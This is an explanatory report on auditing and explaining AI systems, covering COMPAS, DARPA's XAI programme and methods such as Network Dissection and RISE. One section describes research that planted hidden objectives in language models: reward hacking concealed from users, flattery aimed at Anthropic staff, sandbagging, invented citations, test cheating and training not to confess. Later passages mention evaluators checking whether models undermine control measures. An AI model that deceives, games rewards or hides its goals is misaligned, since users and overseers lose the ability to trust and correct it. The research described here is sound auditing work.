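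If an auditor makes the wrong assumption about how a model uses age, the model can appear to use race. Suppose a hidden formula uses only age and gives a score of 10 at age 20, 4 at age 40 and 2 at age 60. Half the people in one racial group are 20 and half are 60, so their average score is 6. Everyone in another racial group is 40 and scores 4. Both groups have an average age of 40, so an auditor who assumes that the score changes with age in a straight line finds no age difference to adjust for. The auditor wrongly concludes that belonging to the first group adds 2 points.

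The reanalysis weakens ProPublica's second claim but doesn't prove the opposite. Rudin, Wang and Coker had to guess the shape of the age curve, and they didn't have all of the defendants' answers to the COMPAS questionnaire. They conclude that the scores *could* have come from a formula that ignores race.

The first claim doesn't depend on how the formula works, because anyone can calculate the error rates from the scores and the later crimes. The dispute is over what counts as fair. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a given score meant about the same risk of reoffending for black and white defendants. Both sides can be right. Suppose there are two groups of 100 people, and in each group 60 per cent of those labelled high-risk reoffend and 20 per cent of those labelled low-risk do. If the system labels 50 people high-risk in the first group, it wrongly labels 20 of the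 60 who don't reoffend, or 33 per cent. If it labels 20 people high-risk in the second group, the figure is 8 of 72, or 11 per cent. The labels are equally reliable in both groups, but people who don't reoffend are three times as likely to be labelled high-risk in the first group as in the second.

The argument over race and age could continue only because the formula was secret. Northpointe's guide for practitioners describes the score for violent crime as a weighted sum of five factors, including age and history of violence, but doesn't give the weights. The scores also didn't fit the straight-line relationship with age that the guide describes. If the company had published its exact formula, a statistician could have seen how it used age and whether race was an input, and a defendant could have checked the calculation. Rudin, Wang and Coker list people with low scores for violence despite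 serious criminal records, and outsiders can't tell whether the formula or a data-entry mistake was responsible. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) counts unchecked inputs among the main harms of secret scores, along with possible violations of defendants' right to due process.

Publishing COMPAS would not have settled which kind of fairness matters. It would also have revealed much less if COMPAS had been a large neural network, because such a model is hard to understand even when it isn't secret.

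### Searching for a planted objective

To find out how much access helps in auditing an opaque model, researchers have planted hidden objectives in language models and asked auditors to find them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model on documents describing supposed errors in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors. The model also exploited others that were described only in the documents, which suggests it had acquired a general objective of earning high scores, even at the user's expense. The researchers also trained it to conceal this objective.

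Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the researchers had done. Three had access to its parameters and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches through the training data. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective.

This supports the case for deeper access, but only one team had black-box access, and it may have differed from the others in skill or luck. The training data also contained documents that described the errors, and in a real audit there may be no such documents to find. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) summarises a later experiment that also supports deeper access. In that experiment, black-box access was not enough to identify models that were sandbagging, or deliberately performing below their ability.

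Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor instead, so that they could repeat the audit thousands of times. They trained versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. They taught each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or through documents describing it. They also used two different methods to train the models not to confess. This produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

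The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. It questioned each model and then made ten guesses about that model's hidden behaviour. The researchers counted an audit as a success if any guess was right. They ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tools.

| What the auditor had in addition to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper that makes the model continue varied pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
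| A helper that makes the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper that forces the model to begin its answers with chosen words | 51.6% |
| Summaries of test conversations from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Changes to the model's neuron activity intended to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals, but they require more control than an ordinary chat window offers. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. When the auditor made this model write the user's side of a conversation, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor then compared how the model treated staff of different companies and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of the version trained on documents. None of the tools that examine the model's internals helped with this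 behaviour.

Those tools helped in some other cases. With ordinary chat alone, the auditor discovered one model's bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 audits. Features from a sparse autoencoder pointed it towards the subject, and it then discovered the bias in 8. But two of the black-box tools each raised the number to 15, and across all the models sparse autoencoders helped little.

How the researchers trained a model often mattered more than which tools the auditor used. Across all tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3 per cent of audits of the easiest group of models, which had learnt their behaviour from documents. It succeeded in 22.2 per cent of audits of the hardest group, which had learnt from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. For this group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about 2 percentage points. An auditor of a real model doesn't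 know which group the model resembles.

Some tools failed because the auditor used them badly. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave the auditor plain-text continuation without a helper, it never used the tool in two thirds of the audits. In another case, a sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of programming-contest problems in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the auditor asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. A stronger auditor might get more out of the tools than these results show.

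The experiment was also easier than a real audit because the auditor knew there was something to find and had ten guesses. The researchers did not measure how often it would accuse a harmless model. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that a behaviour planted through brief, narrow training may be easier to find than one that develops gradually during a model's main training. Their results show that access to a model's internals helps only if the auditor has tools that use it to ask the right questions, but given these limits, they don't show that black-box access is enough.

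### Auditing the process and the outcomes

Auditors may be able to assess a model without reading it. Regulators approve drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials show what the drugs do and inspectors check how companies make them. An auditor could similarly examine how a developer chose its data, tested its model and responded to problems, and then monitor the model's results in use.

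Auditing a model's outcomes works well when failures are frequent, easy to recognise and reversible. New York City, for example, requires bias audits that compare how often automated hiring tools select people from different groups. Such an audit needs only the outcomes, so it works equally well for a formula and a neural network. Auditing outcomes works badly for a failure that happens once in ten million uses and can't be undone. A good development process reduces the risk of such a failure, but a developer can follow every step and still produce a model with a shortcut nobody has noticed.

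Most current rules focus on how a model is developed. In 2020 the US Department of Defense, DARPA's parent organisation, adopted the principle that its AI should be "traceable". Relevant staff must have an appropriate understanding of the technology, and the department's methods, data sources and documentation must be open to audit. The principle doesn't require anyone to be able to explain an individual output.

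The European Union's AI Act contains several transparency duties. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. Since August 2026, companies have had to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, but this disclosure does not explain how the system works. The most demanding duty requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to make them transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the outputs. In 2026 EU legislators agreed to postpone this duty from August 2026 to December 2027 for most high-risk systems, and until 2028 for those built into regulated products.

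In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require large developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, to undergo independent audits every year. The audits start in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In January 2024, Casper and colleagues knew of no voluntary outside audit of a leading proprietary model that had gone beyond black-box access and limited documents. By the end of 2026, several companies had let evaluators work in their offices.

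Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside evaluators need to start work before a model is ready for release. They used to receive a model shortly before its release, but a dangerous model could cause harm while its developer was still training it or using it internally. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Apollo cites an incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The problem arose long before there was a final version to test. Apollo was itself seeking to become an embedded evaluator, but its point about timing doesn't depend on who does the evaluation.

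METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had already tried assessing companies instead of single models. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. In October 2026 Anthropic went further, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team now had access similar to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, the six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require them to remove certain kinds of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into them.

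METR published its first results under this arrangement on 5 November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The review shows that embedded evaluators can publicly disagree with their host on an important point.

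Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which studies how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed from the report most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, so readers know how far they have to rely on its judgement. METR also reported that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, even for people who had seen all of it.

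OpenAI announced narrower agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the measures used to control them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire will analyse models' internals during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve the models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than an independent assessment.

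Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. OpenAI told NPR that it expects to deepen these relationships and that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet.

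There is also no settled way to pay for auditing. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic writes that it and the consulting firm Accenture, another of its evaluators, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

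## What the DARPA programme set out to build

DARPA designed its Explainable AI programme for people without the training of the specialists who now evaluate models inside AI companies, or the weeks or months those specialists have to study a model. One such person is the analyst who has to decide today whether to report two trucks at a loading site. According to Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, the agency began planning the programme in 2015 and spent a year surveying researchers before asking for proposals.

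### An explainable model and an explanation interface

In the 2016 call, Gunning asked each development team for a system with two parts. The explainable model makes the predictions and contains information about them that a person could follow. The explanation interface selects from this information and presents it in words, pictures or a dialogue in which the user can ask for more detail.

Gunning and Aha describe how the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) planned to explain a model that flew a simulated drone. One interface would trace the flight on a map and divide it into segments that the system could explain. Another would let the user examine what the drone was good at and predict how it would perform on a mission.

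DARPA wanted each team to build both the model and the interface that explains it, because an interface can't show information that the model doesn't contain. Gunning told bidders that every team needed specialists in machine learning and in human-computer interaction. The example interface he cited in the call explained a very simple text classifier, but he wanted the teams to explain much more complex models.

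The programme also drew on the psychology of explanation. According to Gunning and Aha, DARPA chose the word "explainable" over "interpretable" or "transparent" partly to reflect this interest. A team led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) said an explanation should work by changing the user's mental model, the user's picture of how the system works and when it will fail. A better mental model should help the user do the task and trust the system only when it deserves trust. An explanation can therefore be accurate and satisfying but still fail if the user's mental model remains wrong. The IHMC team thought users also had to explore borderline cases, including inputs that fool neural networks.

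### Four abilities, from easiest to hardest

Gunning listed what users should gain from the system, roughly in order of difficulty. For the drone that looks for a lost cat, the abilities might be:

1. The user understands one decision, such as why the drone turned left at the barn.
2. The user knows the system's strengths and weaknesses, for instance that it finds cats in open fields but misses them under trees.
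3. The user can predict what the drone will do somewhere new, such as a churchyard at dusk.
4. The user can correct a mistake, so that the drone stops following foxes.

A user can understand, or seem to understand, a single decision without being able to predict the next one. "It went west to avoid the enemy" sounded like a good explanation of the Amidar agent's move, but anyone who believed it would have wrongly expected the agent to cope when the enemies disappeared.

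Correcting a mistake is harder still because it requires changing the model as well as the user's understanding. MYCIN's programmers could rewrite a faulty rule, but a neural network has no separate rule about foxes, and retraining it to ignore them may change how it responds to cats. DARPA doubted whether such correction was possible yet, so the first three abilities were the realistic targets.

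### Eleven teams and two problem areas

DARPA set problems in two areas. In data analysis, a model had to classify events in multimedia data, such as video combined with text, and the explanation had to tell the user something that wasn't obvious from the video alone. In autonomy, a reinforcement-learning agent had to learn a policy for a simulated vehicle or game character. DARPA wanted explanations of the agent's higher-level choices, such as where to fly, but not of how it controlled each motor.

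Gunning expected to fund between 8 and 12 development teams at about $800,000 to $2 million a year each. DARPA chose 11, which at those rates would have cost between $35 million and $88 million over four years. Three teams worked in both areas, three only on autonomy and five only on data analysis. Gunning and Aha list their first test problems, which included these:

| Lead organisation | Area | Examples of first test problems |
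|---|---|---|
| University of California, Berkeley | Both | Questions about images; simulated driving |
| Charles River Analytics | Both | Detecting pedestrians; the game Amidar |
| University of California, Los Angeles | Both | Events filmed by a network of cameras; robots doing daily tasks in virtual reality |
| Oregon State University | Autonomy | A strategy game built for the project |
| PARC | Autonomy | A simulated drone |
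| Carnegie Mellon University | Autonomy | Atari games; mobile service robots |
| SRI International | Data analysis | Questions about images and films |
| Raytheon BBN Technologies | Data analysis | Questions about images and video |
| University of Texas at Dallas | Data analysis | Activities in cooking videos with text |
| Texas A&M University | Data analysis | Social media posts and news articles |
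| Rutgers University | Data analysis | Images, text and events in films |

Most of these problems came from public datasets, games and simulators, which made them easy to repeat and share. But an explanation that helps someone understand a cooking video may not help an analyst interpret surveillance footage.

### How the plan changed

Work began in May 2017. For the first 18 months, each team tested its system on problems it chose. In the remaining 30 months, all the teams were to work on common problems set by the Naval Research Laboratory. Gunning also planned for the laboratory to test existing machine-learning techniques with a basic interface on the same problems. The comparison would have shown which explanations helped most, and whether the new systems were any less accurate.

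DARPA abandoned the common problems because, according to Gunning and colleagues, it soon became clear that exploring many approaches in a range of fields would be more valuable. This breadth made the programme's results harder to compare. If one team's explanations help people answer questions about photographs and another's help them follow a strategy game, any difference in their results may come from the task, the users or the model rather than the explanations. The laboratory concentrated on assessing how well the teams had designed their user studies.

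The psychology team also had to lower its aims. DARPA had asked it for a computational model that could predict how well an explanation would work, which might have let developers discard poor explanations before testing them on people. Gunning and colleagues call this goal "a bridge too far". The team instead produced descriptive models, such as the account of how explanations change a user's mental model. These helped teams decide what to measure but could not predict how well an explanation would work.

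### What became of the toolkit

DARPA planned to finish the programme with a library of software for building explainable systems. The resulting Explainable AI Toolkit (XAITK) combined a searchable collection of the teams' separate contributions with a common software framework. It covered data analysis and autonomy.

Kitware, a software company that was on Berkeley's team, has continued the work in a much narrower form under a Defense Department programme for testing AI. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* describes XAITK as a platform for saliency maps, with a current focus on computer vision. *Xaitk-Saliency*, by Hu, Tunison and colleagues, presents this part of the toolkit as open-source software.

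In November 2024 Kitware (2024) announced a $2.2 million contract to continue developing XAITK and a second toolkit, which tests how changes in images affect the performance of vision models. Kitware still offers both for testing the department's models (*AI Test, Evaluation, and Assurance*). XAITK has therefore outlasted the programme by several years, unlike many research prototypes. But its main users are now people who test models, not the analysts and operators for whom DARPA started the programme. A saliency map also directly addresses only the first of the four abilities.

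### Does explainability cost accuracy?

DARPA expected the teams to face the trade-off between accuracy and explainability shown in Gunning's chart. It wanted to improve the whole range of methods, making deep networks more explainable and readable models such as decision trees more accurate, so that developers would have better options whichever quality they needed most.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objected that the chart was not based on data and that its axes had no units. She also rejected the assumption behind it, arguing that interpretable models often match opaque ones on tabular data, which consist of rows and columns with meaningful labels such as age or blood pressure. For example, the pneumonia model that doctors could read had a slightly higher AUC than random forests on the same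 patients.

A weak version of DARPA's claim does follow from simple mathematics. Let *F* be all the models a developer could train and *I* the smaller set that a person can follow. Then

lowest possible error in *F* ≤ lowest possible error in *I*

because adding more models to choose from can't make the best one worse. But the two sides can be equal. The inequality also concerns the best possible model, while training has to find a good one from limited data. A flexible model may fit accidents in those data and do worse on new cases than a simple model would.

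Rudin also argues that when many models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. D'Amour and colleagues found many models with almost the same accuracy, but their 50 image classifiers were all large neural networks. Having many good models makes it worth searching for a readable one, but doesn't guarantee that the search will succeed.

The 2016 call was less one-sided than the chart. In it, Gunning asked for interpretable models as well as explanations of opaque ones. His examples included Bayesian rule lists, which Rudin had helped develop, and he wanted DARPA to fund such methods "even if their performance is less than optimal". Rudin's larger disagreement was with explaining black boxes at all in high-stakes decisions, which she thought could cause serious harm when an interpretable model would work.

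She proposed that nobody should use an opaque model for a decision that deeply affects people's lives without proving that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which she wrote with colleagues, predicts that people would then rarely, if ever, use black boxes for such decisions. This is extremely hard to prove, because a bank that tries twenty interpretable models without success has shown only that those twenty fall short. Requiring a serious search for an interpretable model would be easier to enforce and would still stop companies from choosing an opaque one by default.

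#### Recent evidence from tabular data

Newer studies mostly find little or no performance gap between opaque and readable models. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), the best opaque model had an AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for a model that adds up a readable curve for each feature. The opaque model therefore ranked about 17 more of every thousand pairs of cases correctly. The paper calls the difference a real loss for the readable model and argues for keeping the opaque model and explaining it with separate tools, which lost little of what the readable model would have shown.

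That approach adds another possible source of error, the explanation software, which someone who reads a model directly doesn't need. During development, the researchers found that the obvious way of reading one explanation tool's output reversed every explanation, so a feature that raised the prediction appeared to lower it. They wrote a test to prevent this mistake.

*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) reports an even smaller gap. Its model reached 82.88 per cent accuracy across 55 datasets, within 0.2 per cent of the opaque model on which it was based. It predicts by taking a weighted average of known cases:

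*ŷ* = *w*₁*y*₁ + *w*₂*y*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*y*ₙ

Here each *y* is the known answer for a past case, and each *w* is that case's weight. If ten past patients each have a weight of 0.1 and seven of them were ill, the predicted risk is 0.7. A doctor could look up all ten, but a neural network still determines which patients count as similar, so the doctor might not learn why the model chose them. Whether the study shows that interpretability involves almost no trade-off depends on whether a list of similar cases is enough of an explanation.

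The result also depends on which interpretable model researchers use for comparison. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network made more readable with a sparse autoencoder. The network matched XGBoost, an accurate method that combines many decision trees, on some datasets and did slightly worse on another. It beat the standard interpretable models on nearly every dataset, so those models gave up some accuracy.

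*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 tabular datasets. When the task was to predict a number, the two methods that usually did best were explainable boosting machines, which add up curves much as the pneumonia model did, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula. A study that represents interpretable models with one of the weaker methods will exaggerate how much accuracy is lost by choosing a readable model. The paper also found that methods designed to produce very compact models took much longer to train.

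#### Images and language

These results provide little evidence about images or text, where the inputs have no convenient labels. A decision tree that branched on individual pixels would be bad at recognising cats, and reading it would not help much. Rudin includes computer vision among the fields where interpretable models could replace black boxes, but such a model first has to turn pixels into features such as ears and whiskers. If a neural network does this, that step may remain opaque. No readable model answers questions or writes programs nearly as well as large language models do.

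Rudin is therefore right that the chart is not evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, and her case is strong for credit scores, criminal records and many medical predictions. But DARPA's main problems involved video and simulated agents, where the trade-off is much harder to avoid.

DARPA later took a more optimistic view. Gunning and colleagues report evidence from the programme that training a model to give explanations can improve its performance. A photograph labelled "cat, because of the whiskers" gives a model more to learn from than one labelled "cat". They caution that such training may not always help. *Improving Explanations* (2026) still describes the trade-off as contentious, partly because researchers have no objective measure of interpretability, which was one axis of the chart DARPA drew ten years earlier.

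### AI Forge, ten years later

On 1 June 2026 DARPA announced AI Forge, a research programme it developed with the US National Science Foundation. The programme funds university teams to work on problems that matter to national security but that AI companies have little commercial reason to solve. Five of its first challenges concerned interpretability.

In 2016 DARPA wanted users to understand why a system had made a decision. It now writes that many methods show only that a feature mattered, and it wants researchers to make testable causal claims by identifying the internal mechanism that produces a decision and predicting how it will behave under stress. Anthropic's experiment with the Texas and California features provides this kind of evidence, because changing the features changed the answer as predicted. DARPA wants to turn such academic demonstrations into tools that operators can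 use to predict and audit a model's behaviour.

Failures that emerge only after a long series of actions are another challenge when investigators can't look inside the model. Suppose an AI agent manages spare parts for a fleet of aircraft, and after 400 steps it has ordered the wrong tyres. An investigator with a complete record could replay the task 400 times, changing a different earlier step each time to see whether the failure disappears. If two steps caused the failure together, there are 79,800 pairs to try, and if the agent's choices involve chance, each replay needs repeating. DARPA wants better ways to isolate the cause, along with records that others can verify, so that operators can assign responsibility and prevent similar failures.

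DARPA also wants people to be able to trace and audit the whole process by which agents set goals, make plans, use software tools and update their own memory. The XAI programme had studied agents too, but mostly in games and simulators, where a debriefing could cover a short mission.

DARPA has also become more wary of explanations that merely sound right. In the 2016 call, Gunning suggested training a second neural network to generate explanations without explicitly identifying the features the original network used. In 2026, DARPA warned that automated explanations can be fluent but unfaithful and can lead people to trust a system too much, so it asked for continuous checks on any system that generates them.

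By autumn 2026 AI Forge had a second set of challenges, listed in GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* on the programme's website. The interpretability part has only two challenges, "Predict Emerging Failure" and "Establish Causal Accountability". Its central question is whether people can detect a failure early enough to act, find its cause and work out how to correct it. Correction, which Gunning had treated as extra credit in 2016, is now part of the main goal. A new research area, AI Assurance, covers checking scientific results that exceed human expertise and deciding whether a system still deserves trust as conditions change.

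The new projects have much less time than the XAI teams did. Each has 12 months, with a budget limit of $1.5 million in the first round, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*. Teams can use leading models and computing power, and DARPA expects them to release their work under permissive open-source licences. The page lists 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results, so AI Forge so far shows only what DARPA thinks is missing.

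## Three ways to make a model explainable

When DARPA planned its first programme, it grouped the most promising research of the time into three strategies. Gunning and Aha define them roughly as follows:

- Deep explanation changes a deep network so that its features are easier to understand, or adds a component that generates explanations.
- Interpretable models have a structure that people can follow, so the model serves as its own explanation.
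- Model induction experiments with a finished model, treating it as a black box, and infers a simpler model of its behaviour.

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model relied on. People can read an interpretable model directly, so there is no separate explanation that could be unfaithful. The other two strategies produce explanations that can be convincing but false.

### Deep explanation

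#### Labelling neurons with Network Dissection

Some neurons in image networks respond mainly to one recognisable thing. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way to measure how many neurons do this. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) describes the method in detail. DARPA's programme helped fund the work.

The method needs a trained image network and a collection of images in which people have marked 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects such as cats. It works on networks whose neurons each scan the whole image, so that a neuron's activity forms a coarse map of where it responds.

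1. The researchers run every image through the network and record one neuron's activity at each location.
2. They keep only the locations where the activity is in that neuron's top 0.5 per cent across the whole collection. These locations, enlarged to the size of the image, are the neuron's region.
3. They compare the region with the marked area for each concept and calculate the overlap, called intersection over union (IoU).

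IoU = Σ |*M* ∩ *L*| / Σ |*M* ∪ *L*|

Here *M* is the neuron's region in an image, *L* is the area marked with the concept, and the sums run over the images. Suppose a neuron's regions contain 1,000 pixels in total, people marked 3,000 pixels as "cat", and 600 pixels are in both. The union has 1,000 + 3,000 − 600 = 3,400 pixels, so the IoU is 600/3,400, or about 0.18.

The neuron counts as a detector for a concept if the IoU is above 0.04, and it takes the label of the concept with the highest score. This threshold is so low that the neuron in the example would still pass with only 160 of its 1,000 pixels on cats (an IoU of 0.042). A neuron labelled "cat" can therefore be active on a good deal besides cats.

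Zhou and colleagues asked people to check the labels. For the last scanning layer of the networks they tested, people accepted the method's labels in 71 per cent of votes, compared with 91 per cent for labels that people had written. The figures for the first layer were lower, at 37 and 82 per cent, partly because textures are hard to name.

The labels can also explain a single answer. In one version, a simple classifier multiplies each neuron's activity by a weight and adds up the products, the largest of which show which neurons contributed most. For a photograph that the classifier correctly identified as gardening, these neurons had labels such as "person", "arm" and "potted plant". It mistook another gardening photograph for someone cutting vegetables, possibly because one of these neurons had responded to the ground as if it were a table. A developer who sees this could add more photographs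 of bare soil to the training data.

The method misses concepts that nobody has marked, such as the corner of a room, and concepts that the network represents with several neurons together. Zhou and colleagues showed how much this can matter by replacing the 256 neurons of one layer with random mixtures of the same neurons. The mixtures contained the same information but matched 80 per cent fewer concepts. A network can be much harder to read and still be almost as accurate. In a related test, a network whose later layers were retrained to work with such mixtures reached 51.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 51.9 per cent for one that kept the original neurons.

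Labels can also go out of date. When the researchers retrained a network that recognised objects to recognise scenes, only 139 of the 256 neurons in one layer still detected the same concept. One that had detected white dogs came to detect waterfalls. Someone who shares a network with a list of its neurons' labels would have to warn the recipient that retraining may make the list wrong.

#### Masking the image with RISE

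Network Dissection needs access to a network's internals. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) presented RISE, which needs only black-box access and so could also count as model induction. They were at Boston University, which was part of Berkeley's team in the programme.

RISE takes one image and one possible answer, such as "cat". It hides random parts of the image, records the model's probability for that answer each time, and gives every pixel a score:

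*S*(λ) ≈ (1 / (*N* × E[*M*])) × Σ *f*(*I* ⊙ *M*ᵢ) × *M*ᵢ(λ)

*I* is the image, *M*ᵢ is one of *N* random masks, and *M*ᵢ(λ) is 1 if the mask leaves pixel λ visible and 0 if it hides the pixel. The symbol ⊙ denotes pixel-by-pixel multiplication, *f* is the model's probability, and E[*M*] is the average share of the image that a mask leaves visible. The score is therefore the average probability over the masks that leave pixel λ visible.

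Suppose a photograph has three regions: a cat's head, its tail and a sofa. The model outputs 0.9 for "cat" when the sofa is visible and 0.1 when it isn't. There are eight ways to hide or show the regions, and each region is visible in four of them. A region's score is the model's average output over those four. The sofa scores 0.9. The head and tail each score 0.5, because the sofa is visible in only two of their four cases. A saliency map of these scores would highlight the sofa and show that the model relies on it instead of the cat. But the head and tail score 0.5 despite having no influence on the output, so only the differences between scores are meaningful.

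A real image has too many pixels to hide in every combination, so Petsiuk and colleagues generate random masks. To make each one, they start with a grid of 7 by 7 cells, hide each cell with a probability of one half, enlarge the grid smoothly to 224 by 224 pixels and shift it by a random amount. They used 4,000 masks per image for one network and 8,000 for another.

In one photograph of several sheep, a network also detected a cow. The map for "cow" highlighted the only black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training data may have contained few black sheep, but the map doesn't show this. It shows only where the evidence was, so the user has to work out whether the colour, shape, texture or something else mattered.

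RISE is slow because it queries the model thousands of times per image. Its maps can also be noisy, especially when the objects in an image differ in size, because it uses only a sample of the possible masks. The masked images are also unlike anything in the training data. Petsiuk and colleagues note a similar problem in tests that reveal parts of an image on a plain background, where a classifier may label an oval patch as a balloon. Part of a pixel's score may therefore reflect the model's response to strange images rather than to the original.

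RISE is still in use. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for systems that locate objects in images, describes it as applicable to any vision model.

#### Correcting answers with Guided Zoom

In *Guided Zoom*, Bargal, Zunino and colleagues (2018) used saliency maps to improve a classifier's answers instead of showing the maps to people. When a network has to distinguish similar species, its first choice is often wrong, but the right answer is usually among its top few. For dog breeds, the network's first choice was right 86.9 per cent of the time, and its top five included the right answer 98.9 per cent of the time.

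Guided Zoom takes a network's top three candidates for an image and finds the patch that most supports each one. A second network, trained on patches that supported correct answers in the training data, scores how well each patch fits its candidate. The program then blacks out each patch and repeats the check on the next most important one, for three rounds in total. It combines the original answer, weighted at 0.4, with the evidence from the three rounds, weighted at 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. In one example, the first network misclassified a yellow-breasted chat as a yellow-throated vireo, but the evidence from the patches supported the right species.

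DARPA presented the method as an example of explanation improving performance. Turek gives these results:

| Dataset | Ordinary network | With Guided Zoom |
|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species | 82.3% | 85.0% |
| 120 dog breeds | 86.9% | 88.3% |
| 100 aircraft variants | 87.5% | 88.9% |

Bargal and colleagues report slightly higher final figures for dogs and aircraft, 88.4 and 89.1 per cent. For birds, the improvement removes about one error in seven. Some of the improvement may come from adding a second network that receives a close-up of the details, rather than from checking the first network's reasons.

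Turek's slides also say that the method confirms that the classifier is "looking in the correct locations". This claim is too strong, because the second network learns what counts as good evidence from the same training images. If most of the cats in those images sat on sofas and the first network relied on the sofas, many of the patches would show sofas. Guided Zoom would then treat a sofa as good evidence for a cat. It can detect evidence that is unusual for a class, but not a shortcut that is present throughout the training set.

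#### Explanations in sentences

A written explanation can include what a saliency map leaves out, for instance that the colour of a bird's eye matters. In *Generating Visual Explanations* (2016), Hendricks, Akata and colleagues trained a network to write such explanations about birds. The network receives a photograph and the species a classifier has predicted. For a western grebe, it might mention the long white neck, the pointed yellow beak and the red eye.

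It is trained both to imitate descriptions that people wrote for bird photographs and to earn a reward, *R* = *p*(*C* | *w*), where *w* is the sentence and *C* is the correct species. A separate program estimates this probability from the sentence alone. A sentence about a white bird with grey wings earns a small reward because it fits many species, while one that mentions a feature typical of a single species earns more.

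Neither goal depends on which features the classifier used. If it recognised grebes by the water around them, the writing network would still learn to mention the neck and the red eye, because people describe those features and they identify the species. Hendricks and colleagues distinguish "introspection", which explains how a model reached its output, from "justification", which explains how the output fits the visible evidence. They chose justification because they thought it more useful to people who aren't experts in computer vision.

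A justification can even misdescribe the photograph. If most birds of a species have red eyes, the writing network can learn to mention red eyes without using the image. Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Grounding Visual Explanations*, addressed this with a "phrase-critic". Their system generates 100 candidate sentences, splits each into phrases such as "red beak", and looks for each phrase in the image. The critic then scores how well the phrases match the image. It learns this from correct sentences and altered copies, in which "yellow belly" might become "yellow beak". The system discards clumsy sentences and picks the one that best matches the image. This makes the sentence more likely to describe the bird correctly, but the classifier may still have relied on the water.

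Another Berkeley system learnt from people's reasons instead of their descriptions. For *Multimodal Explanations* (2018), Park, Hendricks and colleagues collected 41,817 explanations for answers to questions about images and 54,090 for activities shown in photographs. People explained the activities by completing the sentence "I can tell the person is doing [activity] because". When asked whether a meal is healthy, the system might answer "no", mention a hot dog and highlight it in the image.

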